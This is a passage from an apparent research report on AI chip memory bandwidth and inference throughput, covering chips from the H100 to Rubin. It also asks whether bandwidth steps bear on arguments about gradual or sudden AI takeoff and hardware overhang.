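Operators usually have to meet a speed that users will accept, which makes the gain from a bandwidth step very uneven. Suppose each user of the 70-billion-weight model has a cache of 1 GB, or about 3,000 tokens of text. The B300 and Rubin both have 288 GB of memory, enough for the weights and the caches of 148 users. In the time allowed for one token, the chip has to read the weights and every user's cache once. The table shows how many users each chip can serve in decode, ignoring prompts and delays.

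| Required tokens per second for each user | Users on a B300 | Users on Rubin | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 148 | 148 | 1.0× |
| 30 | 126 | 148 | 1.2× |
| 40 | 60 | 148 | 2.5× |
| 50 | 20 | 148 | 7.4× |
| 100 | 0 | 52 | no limit |

At 20 tokens per second per user, memory capacity is the limit, and faster memory adds no users. At 50, the B300 spends nearly all the allowed time reading the weights and can serve few users, so a 2.4-fold step in bandwidth becomes a 7.4-fold step in output. At 100, the B300 can't reach the required speed at all. A published output ratio between two chips is therefore of little use without the per-user speed at which it was measured.

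### Measured gains between chips

The H100 and H200 differ only in their memory, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Nvidia claimed that the H200 ran a model with 70 billion weights up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. That exceeds the 1.43-fold increase in bandwidth, which is the largest speedup that bandwidth alone could produce under the roofline model.

The H200 also has 76% more memory, which probably accounts for the rest. The model's weights take up 70 GB when stored in 8-bit numbers, leaving 10 GB for caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. The H200 can therefore serve many more users at once and spread each reading of the weights across them. The maker's "up to" figure is also a best case. At the same group size, or for one user at a time, the gain should be at most 1.43 times.

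Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks both have 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has about 50% more 4-bit arithmetic speed and memory capacity. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, the GB300 produced up to 1.4 times as much text as the GB200 with the model DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Wccftech reports a lead of up to 1.5 times in work where quick responses matter, citing tests by the Large Model Systems Organization. Output can therefore rise by 40% or more with no change in bandwidth, so bandwidth was not the only limit in these tests.

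The B300 has 1.67 times the H200's bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis measured both chips on the Kimi K2.5 family with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

| Tokens per second for each user | H200, tokens per second per chip | B300, tokens per second per chip | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 867 | 2,181 | 2.5× |
| 58 | 700 | 1,575 | 2.3× |
| 75 | 548 | 1,173 | 2.1× |

The gain shrinks towards the bandwidth ratio as users need faster answers. This fits the worked examples, because faster answers require smaller groups, where bandwidth matters more and arithmetic and capacity matter less. The B300 also costs more to run, but its cost per token is lower. At 40 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $0.29 on the B300 and $0.39 on the H200, about a quarter less.

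Other comparisons give far larger gains. Tech Edition (2025) reports a fourfold gain from the H200 to the B200 on Llama 3.3 70B, at 50 tokens per second for each user. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, which replays real coding sessions, a GB300 rack produced 169 times as many tokens per chip as H200s at 107 tokens per second for each user. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which need 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has only 1.1 TB, so at least two servers must share the model and exchange results over slower links. The H200s produced only 70 tokens per second per chip, so the 169-fold gap mostly reflects how poorly they run a very large model at that per-user speed.

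NVIDIA claims that a Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. The claim may be accurate at that speed, but a buyer who serves users at 40 tokens per second should expect a much smaller gain.

### Epoch AI's inference index

Ranking chips for inference requires choosing a workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents vary widely in how much bandwidth and memory capacity they need for each FLOP/s, depending on the task and the model's design. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index in November. The index is based on one demanding workload, an agent with a very long text already in its cache. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew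 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Most of the difference comes from Blackwell. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of agent capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak arithmetic. Per unit of 8-bit arithmetic, they had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of the other chips. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47% of agent capacity, the B200 and GB200 for 26%, and Google's Ironwood TPU for about 14%.

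One GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, but it has only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about twice the capacity. Much of the eightfold gain must come from the fast links within a rack and from 4-bit arithmetic. From the GB300 to Rubin, the index rises about 2.2-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold, while capacity doesn't change. Nearly all of Rubin's bandwidth step would therefore reach output in this workload, but 4-bit throughput also rose 2.3-fold, so the ratio alone can't separate the two effects.

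The index assumes that every chip has equally good software, which favours new chips whose software is still immature. It also shows signs that growth will slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock.

In May, Epoch AI had estimated a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and text length. It reasoned that total compute was growing 3.4-fold and total bandwidth 4.1-fold, and that the slower of the two would limit growth in the long run. The 4.6-fold figure exceeds both, partly because it also counts memory capacity and links and partly because it covers the year in which Blackwell took over. The workload matters more than either growth rate. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second from 8,000-token prompts but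 only 500 million from 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold difference.

### How software moves the limit

Engineers change the balance between bandwidth and arithmetic much more often than chipmakers do. Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, has an effect similar to a bandwidth step because a chip can read weights four times as fast when they shrink from 16 bits to 4. The B200 also calculates four times as fast with 4-bit weights, so its balance stays the same. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic units and gains less in calculation, so quantisation moves it towards the arithmetic limit.

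Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only a small part of their weights for each token, so serving one user requires reading far less data from memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that the sparse model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB of weights per token at 4 bits, so a server with eight B200s and 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth could in theory produce about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. Delays between the chips would keep the real figure well below that.

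With many users, the saving disappears, because each user's token needs different weights and the chips end up reading almost all of them. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, the rack reads all 500 GB of weights for every decode step, although each token uses only a fraction of them. Each token still needs little arithmetic, so a sparse model needs many more users than a dense one before arithmetic becomes the limit. A large rack makes this easier. SemiWiki, summarising SemiAnalysis's tests, reports that spreading a sparse model across 72 linked GPUs makes loading the weights far more efficient.

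Compressing the cache shifts the limit on decode speed from memory bandwidth toward arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token instead of the full cache entry. Its cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 MB, compared with roughly 2 GB for Llama 405B, which does not use this compression. The chip also does about four times as much attention arithmetic in decode. This may be why Davies and colleagues find that DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same method, has twice the arithmetic intensity of Llama 405B.

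Longer prompts add still more arithmetic, because attention work grows with the square of the text length. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI's rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users instead of 869. Epoch AI nevertheless describes long requests as more limited by memory. That would hold for agents whose earlier text is already in the cache, because they skip most of the prefill arithmetic but still reread the cache for every token. Long conversations can also fill the HBM, and SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

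In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens in a row and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this speeds up decode about threefold and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. If prefill and decode took turns, those figures would imply that bandwidth limited between 56% and 75% of the running time. A 2.4-fold bandwidth step would then multiply output by 1.5 to 1.8.

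The software and hardware gains overlap, however, because bandwidth limits only 30% to 50% of the remaining time once an operator has adopted speculative decoding. The same 2.4-fold step then multiplies output by only 1.2 to 1.4, unless the operator also serves users in smaller groups and uses the spare bandwidth to answer each one faster.

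## What the steps mean for arguments about sudden AI progress

Forecasters use hardware trends partly to judge how much warning people will get before AI becomes very powerful. Writers on AI safety call the transition to very powerful AI takeoff and disagree about whether it will be gradual or sudden. Christiano (2018) defended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) took a similar position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

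### The argument from smooth hardware

Neither text relies mainly on hardware. Christiano's chief reason is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. He predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. But he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about his debate with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI Impacts' chief reason is that large jumps are rare across technologies, and it knew of no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception.

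Hardware comes in where AI Impacts considers the possibility that today's methods already suffice for AGI. Developers would then only need to gather enough hardware, which people have traditionally expected to be a gradual process. AI Impacts mentioned that some people disagree and left the question to a later section. Its reasoning and Christiano's together suggest an argument with four premises:

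1. For a given method, the amount of work an AI system can do depends on the hardware it runs on.
2. Hardware improves gradually, as the trend in compute per dollar suggests.
3. Developers already use about as much hardware as is worth paying for, so they have no large unused reserve.
4. AI output responds gradually to additional hardware.

If all four are true, the best system at any moment is only a little better than the best one a few months earlier.

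AI Impacts defends the third premise by saying that developers would be unlikely to ignore a cheap way to improve their systems until the last moment. It allows for an exception if it suddenly becomes possible to use more hardware to great effect, but it knew of no particular reason to expect that. A large step in memory bandwidth could be such a reason.

Yudkowsky mostly disputes the fourth premise. He gives the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average but grows without outside help at 1.001. He also points out that human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains but have had a far larger effect on the world. He is concerned with thresholds in what an AI system can do, so even perfectly smooth growth in bandwidth would not refute his argument. The memory bandwidth objection concerns the second premise and does not settle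 who is right about the fourth.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts chose technologies that people thought had advanced suddenly, picked measures of their progress, and searched the historical data for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Across 38 trends (37 in a shorter summary), it found 88 such jumps, 39 of them worth a century or more. Many came from patchy records where the earlier trend was unclear, and AI Impacts judged only 20 to be robust.

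Ten events caused robust jumps of at least a century. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, only 12 of the 38 trends contained a large robust jump, and only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. At that rate, there would be an 86% chance of finding none among the eleven Nvidia flagships tested earlier. The absence of a hundred-year jump in memory bandwidth is therefore expected, and is only weak evidence about whether bandwidth is unusually smooth.

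Telecommunications is the closest comparison in the sample. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, although optical fibre replaced copper around 1980. It also found none in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012, though the AlexNet result rests on only two earlier years of contest data.

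The size of some jumps depends heavily on what one measures. The 1858 telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, a bandwidth step can greatly help a chip generating answers for a few users but do almost nothing for one processing long prompts.

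Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts suggests that people who expect a very large gain from reaching some level of performance will pay nearly as much as the gain is worth. Performance can then jump without a jump in performance per dollar. Accelerators partly fit this pattern, since Nvidia's prices rose along with bandwidth for years and a dollar bought only about twice as much bandwidth in 2025 as in 2016.

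### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

AI Impacts measures discontinuity by how far a new data point is from the earlier trend. In debates about AI, people also call a change "discontinuous" when it is too fast for anyone to react to, or when nobody saw it coming.

The intercontinental missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of trend in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. An observer could still have predicted the jump, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to coast that far unpowered. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so the speed record was bound to jump once a rocket could fly far enough. The 1987 superconductor was also off the trend, but it was a surprise, because it worked above 90 kelvin and physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

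A change can also follow an existing trend and still be too fast to react to. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but deadly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If AI starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3% a year, the whole economy grows by 4% in the first year and by 53% in the eighth, although neither part's growth rate changes.

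In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He described these probabilities as still in flux. A three-year takeoff could be too fast for governments to manage even if progress were smooth throughout.

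Steps in bandwidth should have little effect at either end of Davidson's range. In a three-month takeoff, developers would have to rely almost entirely on chips they already had. In a ten-year takeoff, they would buy several generations of chips, and the steps would largely average out. A new generation could make the most difference in a takeoff of one to three years, because whether it arrived early or late would change how much hardware developers had.

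### When the limiting input takes a step

Evidence for the second premise usually comes from compute per dollar, but a language model writing an answer often runs out of memory bandwidth first. In simplified form:

output = min(output that arithmetic allows, output that bandwidth allows, output that memory capacity allows)

Output can jump only if the input limiting it jumps. If each of these limits grows smoothly, a switch from one to another changes only the growth rate of output, because the two limits are equal at the moment of the switch. Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed on Nvidia's flagships, so a switch from arithmetic to bandwidth as the limit would slow output growth.

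The next hardware limit also caps the gain from a jump in bandwidth. If arithmetic allows 100 units of output and bandwidth allows 40, a 2.4-fold rise in bandwidth takes output to 96, but a tenfold rise takes it only to 100.

Bandwidth rises in large steps, but by AI Impacts' method Rubin is only 2.3 years ahead of the flagship trend, and no chip in the combined record of Nvidia and AMD is more than 1.4 years ahead. The second premise therefore holds if "gradually" means staying within ten years of the trend. But bandwidth can at least double from one record-setting chip to the next, so the premise fails if it requires small increases between chips.

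People outside the industry also get advance notice of these steps. Nvidia revealed its move to stacked memory about two years ahead, and Rubin's memory type, capacity and launch period more than a year ahead. The size of Rubin's step was still partly a surprise. It shipped with 1.48 times the bandwidth first announced, a difference equal to about 1.4 years of growth at the flagships' long-run rate. A forecaster who instead multiplied eight stacks by the bandwidth per stack in JEDEC's HBM4 standard would have been too low by a factor of 1.17, or about half a year of growth.

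A step also looks much smaller next to the growth in the total number and speed of chips. The table below shows how long normal growth would take to match the rise from the B300 to Rubin. The last three rows assume that customers replace every chip with Rubin overnight, which greatly overstates the speed of the change.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Rise | Time for normal growth to match it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
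| Bandwidth of Nvidia's best flagship | 1.3× | 2.4× | 3.3 years |
| Total AI compute | 3.3× | 2.4× | 9 months |
| Total bandwidth of AI chips | 4.1× | 2.4× | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 2.2× | 6 months |

In practice, buyers take several quarters to switch, and a 2.4-fold step raises output only 1.9-fold if bandwidth limits 80% of the running time.

However, the comparison with total growth is somewhat circular because better chips cause much of that growth. From early 2024 to late 2025, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold grew 1.3-fold a year, while their combined bandwidth grew 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips accounted for about two thirds of the growth in bandwidth. If Nvidia had delayed Blackwell by a year, total bandwidth would have grown far more slowly.

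If a memory shortage kept makers from selling many more chips, growth in total bandwidth could also depend more on the generational steps, although it would be slower overall. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implies about 30% more wafers for HBM. If the number of stacks grew only that fast and each stack kept the same bandwidth, total bandwidth shipped would take 3.3 years to grow 2.4-fold. Moving the same number of stacks from the B300's design to Rubin's would produce that increase as soon as buyers had switched.

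### Idle arithmetic as a hardware overhang

The argument's third premise assumes that there is no large reserve of unused hardware. Writers on AI call such a reserve an overhang, but they use the word in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is ready. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses a similar term for new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, from 2023, recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. If the term must have one meaning, the post suggests the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

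Personal computers were powerful enough for championship-level chess before the software existed. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish matches Deep Blue's playing strength on an ordinary personal computer processor from 1994. The post predicts that future algorithms will make similar use of today's hardware, with gains of a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but its tests cover only chess.

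Memory bandwidth seems to create an overhang too. In the earlier example, a B200 running a 70-billion-weight model for 32 users can read the weights fast enough for only about 1,830 tokens per second, while its arithmetic units could produce about 17,900. If faster memory suddenly let the chip use all of that idle capacity, output could rise about tenfold.

Faster memory comes only with new chips, however, and nobody can add Rubin's memory to a B200. New chips also bring their own arithmetic units and don't raise the utilization of existing ones.

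Operators could get around this by using old chips to process prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and new chips to generate answers. In the same 32-user example, a B200 spends 3.6 seconds on prompts and 17.5 on answers. If it only processed prompts, it could keep about two Rubins busy generating answers. The three chips together would produce only 7% more than if each did both jobs, because Rubin is already much better balanced for this workload. This calculation ignores the time to move data between the chips, which would reduce the gain further.

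New software can use arithmetic capacity that sits idle on chips already in data centres, without a hardware launch. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. If every operator adopted it on the same day, the gain would equal five to seven months of growth in total AI compute, which grows 3.3-fold a year. A method that used all of the B200's arithmetic capacity in the 32-user example would equal almost two years of that growth.

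Better memory leaves a smaller share of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so new software that needs fewer bytes per token would have less room to speed the chip up. In the 32-user example, Rubin's arithmetic units could produce about 6.5 times as many tokens as its memory allows, compared with about ten times on the B200.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, offers a general reply to claims of an overhang, arguing that people would already have put spare resources to use while the AI was still weaker than a human. Operators do have strong reasons to keep expensive chips busy, and they already serve users in groups and read new prompts while writing other answers. But they also choose smaller groups to give faster answers, which is partly why some of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle. They could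 use some of that capacity right away if customers accepted slower replies.

Memory bandwidth also limits the kind of overhang that worries AI safety writers most. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training could use the same chips to run many copies. Estimating the number of copies from the chips' FLOP/s would give a figure about ten times too high in the B200 example. AI Impacts adds that many copies produce a jump only if the new system is already much better than the one it replaces. Otherwise, people would just be replacing many copies of one program with many copies of a slightly better one.

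Some people argue that overhang is a reason to build AI quickly, since a world that already uses most of its chips for the best AI systems has few left for a sudden expansion. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls this "suicidal" because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. Racing would not remove the part of the overhang that comes from memory, because memory limits can leave most of a chip's arithmetic units idle even when the chip is in constant use.

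### Thresholds of size and speed

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Planes had been improving for 16 years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way, so their accumulated gains in speed showed up in the record all at once.

Accelerators have similar thresholds. A model either fits in a group of closely connected chips or has to exchange data over slower links, and an AI agent may be useful only if it answers quickly enough. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model whose users each have 1 GB of cache, a single B300 cannot reach 100 tokens per second for even one user, while one Rubin, with 2.4 times the bandwidth, serves 52 users at that speed.

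The threshold disappears if the operator spreads the model over several chips. The table uses Erdil's communication times for the same model and speed, and covers only the writing of answers.

| Chips sharing the model | Users per B300 | Users per Rubin | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 52 | no limit |
| 2 | 8 | 117 | 15× |
| 4 | 40 | 145 | 3.6× |
| 8 | 53 | 152 | 2.9× |

When eight chips share the model, the gain is close to the 2.4-fold rise in bandwidth, because reading the weights takes less of each chip's time. Nvidia sells both chips in groups of at least eight, so operators would normally have this option. The calculation assumes that the links between the chips can handle the extra traffic, which is harder to guarantee with more users.

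AI Impacts' general reply to threshold arguments fits this example well. If a gun firing at 500 metres per second were a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed as early as possible, and buyers would pay for it. Likewise, operators who badly need 100 tokens per second can buy more chips per user before the faster generation arrives, so for them the new chip lowers the price of a speed they already have.

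This reply is weaker at the highest speeds, where adding chips doesn't help because they spend too long exchanging data. In Erdil's model, one user can get at most about 333 tokens per second on B200s and 480 on Rubins, at any price. An agent's task that takes an hour on B200s would take about 42 minutes on Rubins, if the agent spends all its time producing text. But an agent that becomes useful only at 400 tokens per second would be unusual. People and tasks need different speeds, so users cross their thresholds at different times.

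Very large models are stronger evidence for thresholds. SemiAnalysis measured a 169-fold gap between a GB300 rack and H200s on Kimi K3. Most of that gap comes from memory capacity and fast links, which can both improve in a year when bandwidth does not. A forecaster who tracked only bandwidth or only compute per dollar would miss the jump.

### First shipments to a few laboratories

A single company's memory bandwidth can jump even when the total across all chips grows smoothly. Suppose an AI laboratory has 100,000 B300s and receives the first 100,000 Rubins. Its total bandwidth rises from 0.8 million to 2.7 million TB/s, a factor of 3.4. The same shipment adds less than 3% to the roughly 70 million TB/s that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Outsiders who followed only the global total would see little change, although the laboratory's capacity to run models had more than tripled.

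Most of that increase comes from doubling the number of chips. If the laboratory had received 100,000 more B300s, its bandwidth would have doubled, so the new memory contributes a further factor of 1.7. A rival would not have to wait long for the same hardware, since Blackwell made up 61% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia sold in Blackwell's second quarter. The rival could also use AMD's or Google's chips to catch up. A lead of two or three quarters could still matter in a takeoff that lasted less than a year, though Davidson thinks a longer takeoff is more likely.

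A laboratory can also expand a promising project by moving chips from other projects. Yudkowsky imagines developers who become excited about a result and give it ten times as much GPU time. They could do this with chips they already own, and outsiders might not learn about it until later. Bandwidth steps add to this risk of surprise, but a tenfold reallocation is a much larger change than one chip generation.

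### SRAM designs outside the trend

Cerebras's SRAM-based CS-3 is about 33 years ahead of the accelerator trend in bandwidth, so it could be the jump that a forecast based on HBM would miss. But matching the bandwidth of all the AI chips Epoch AI counted would take about 3,300 of these machines, which together would have only about 145 TB of memory. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB with 4-bit weights, so they could hold about 100 copies of it, before allowing any space for users' text. Memory capacity would limit them long before they could replace the world's other accelerators. They could still run a small number of very fast agents, which might be valuable to a laboratory that wanted quick results on a few problems.

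The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is a similar case in AI Impacts' sample. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. But its owners never filled its cargo holds, it lost money for years, and it did not change how most goods crossed the ocean.

The comparison can't show whether SRAM chips will do better commercially. But Cerebras announced the CS-3 in early 2024, so any effect on AI has had more than two years to appear. A future SRAM chip would be more likely to cause a sudden change in AI output if it also had much more memory, because operators could then move large models to it using fewer chips.
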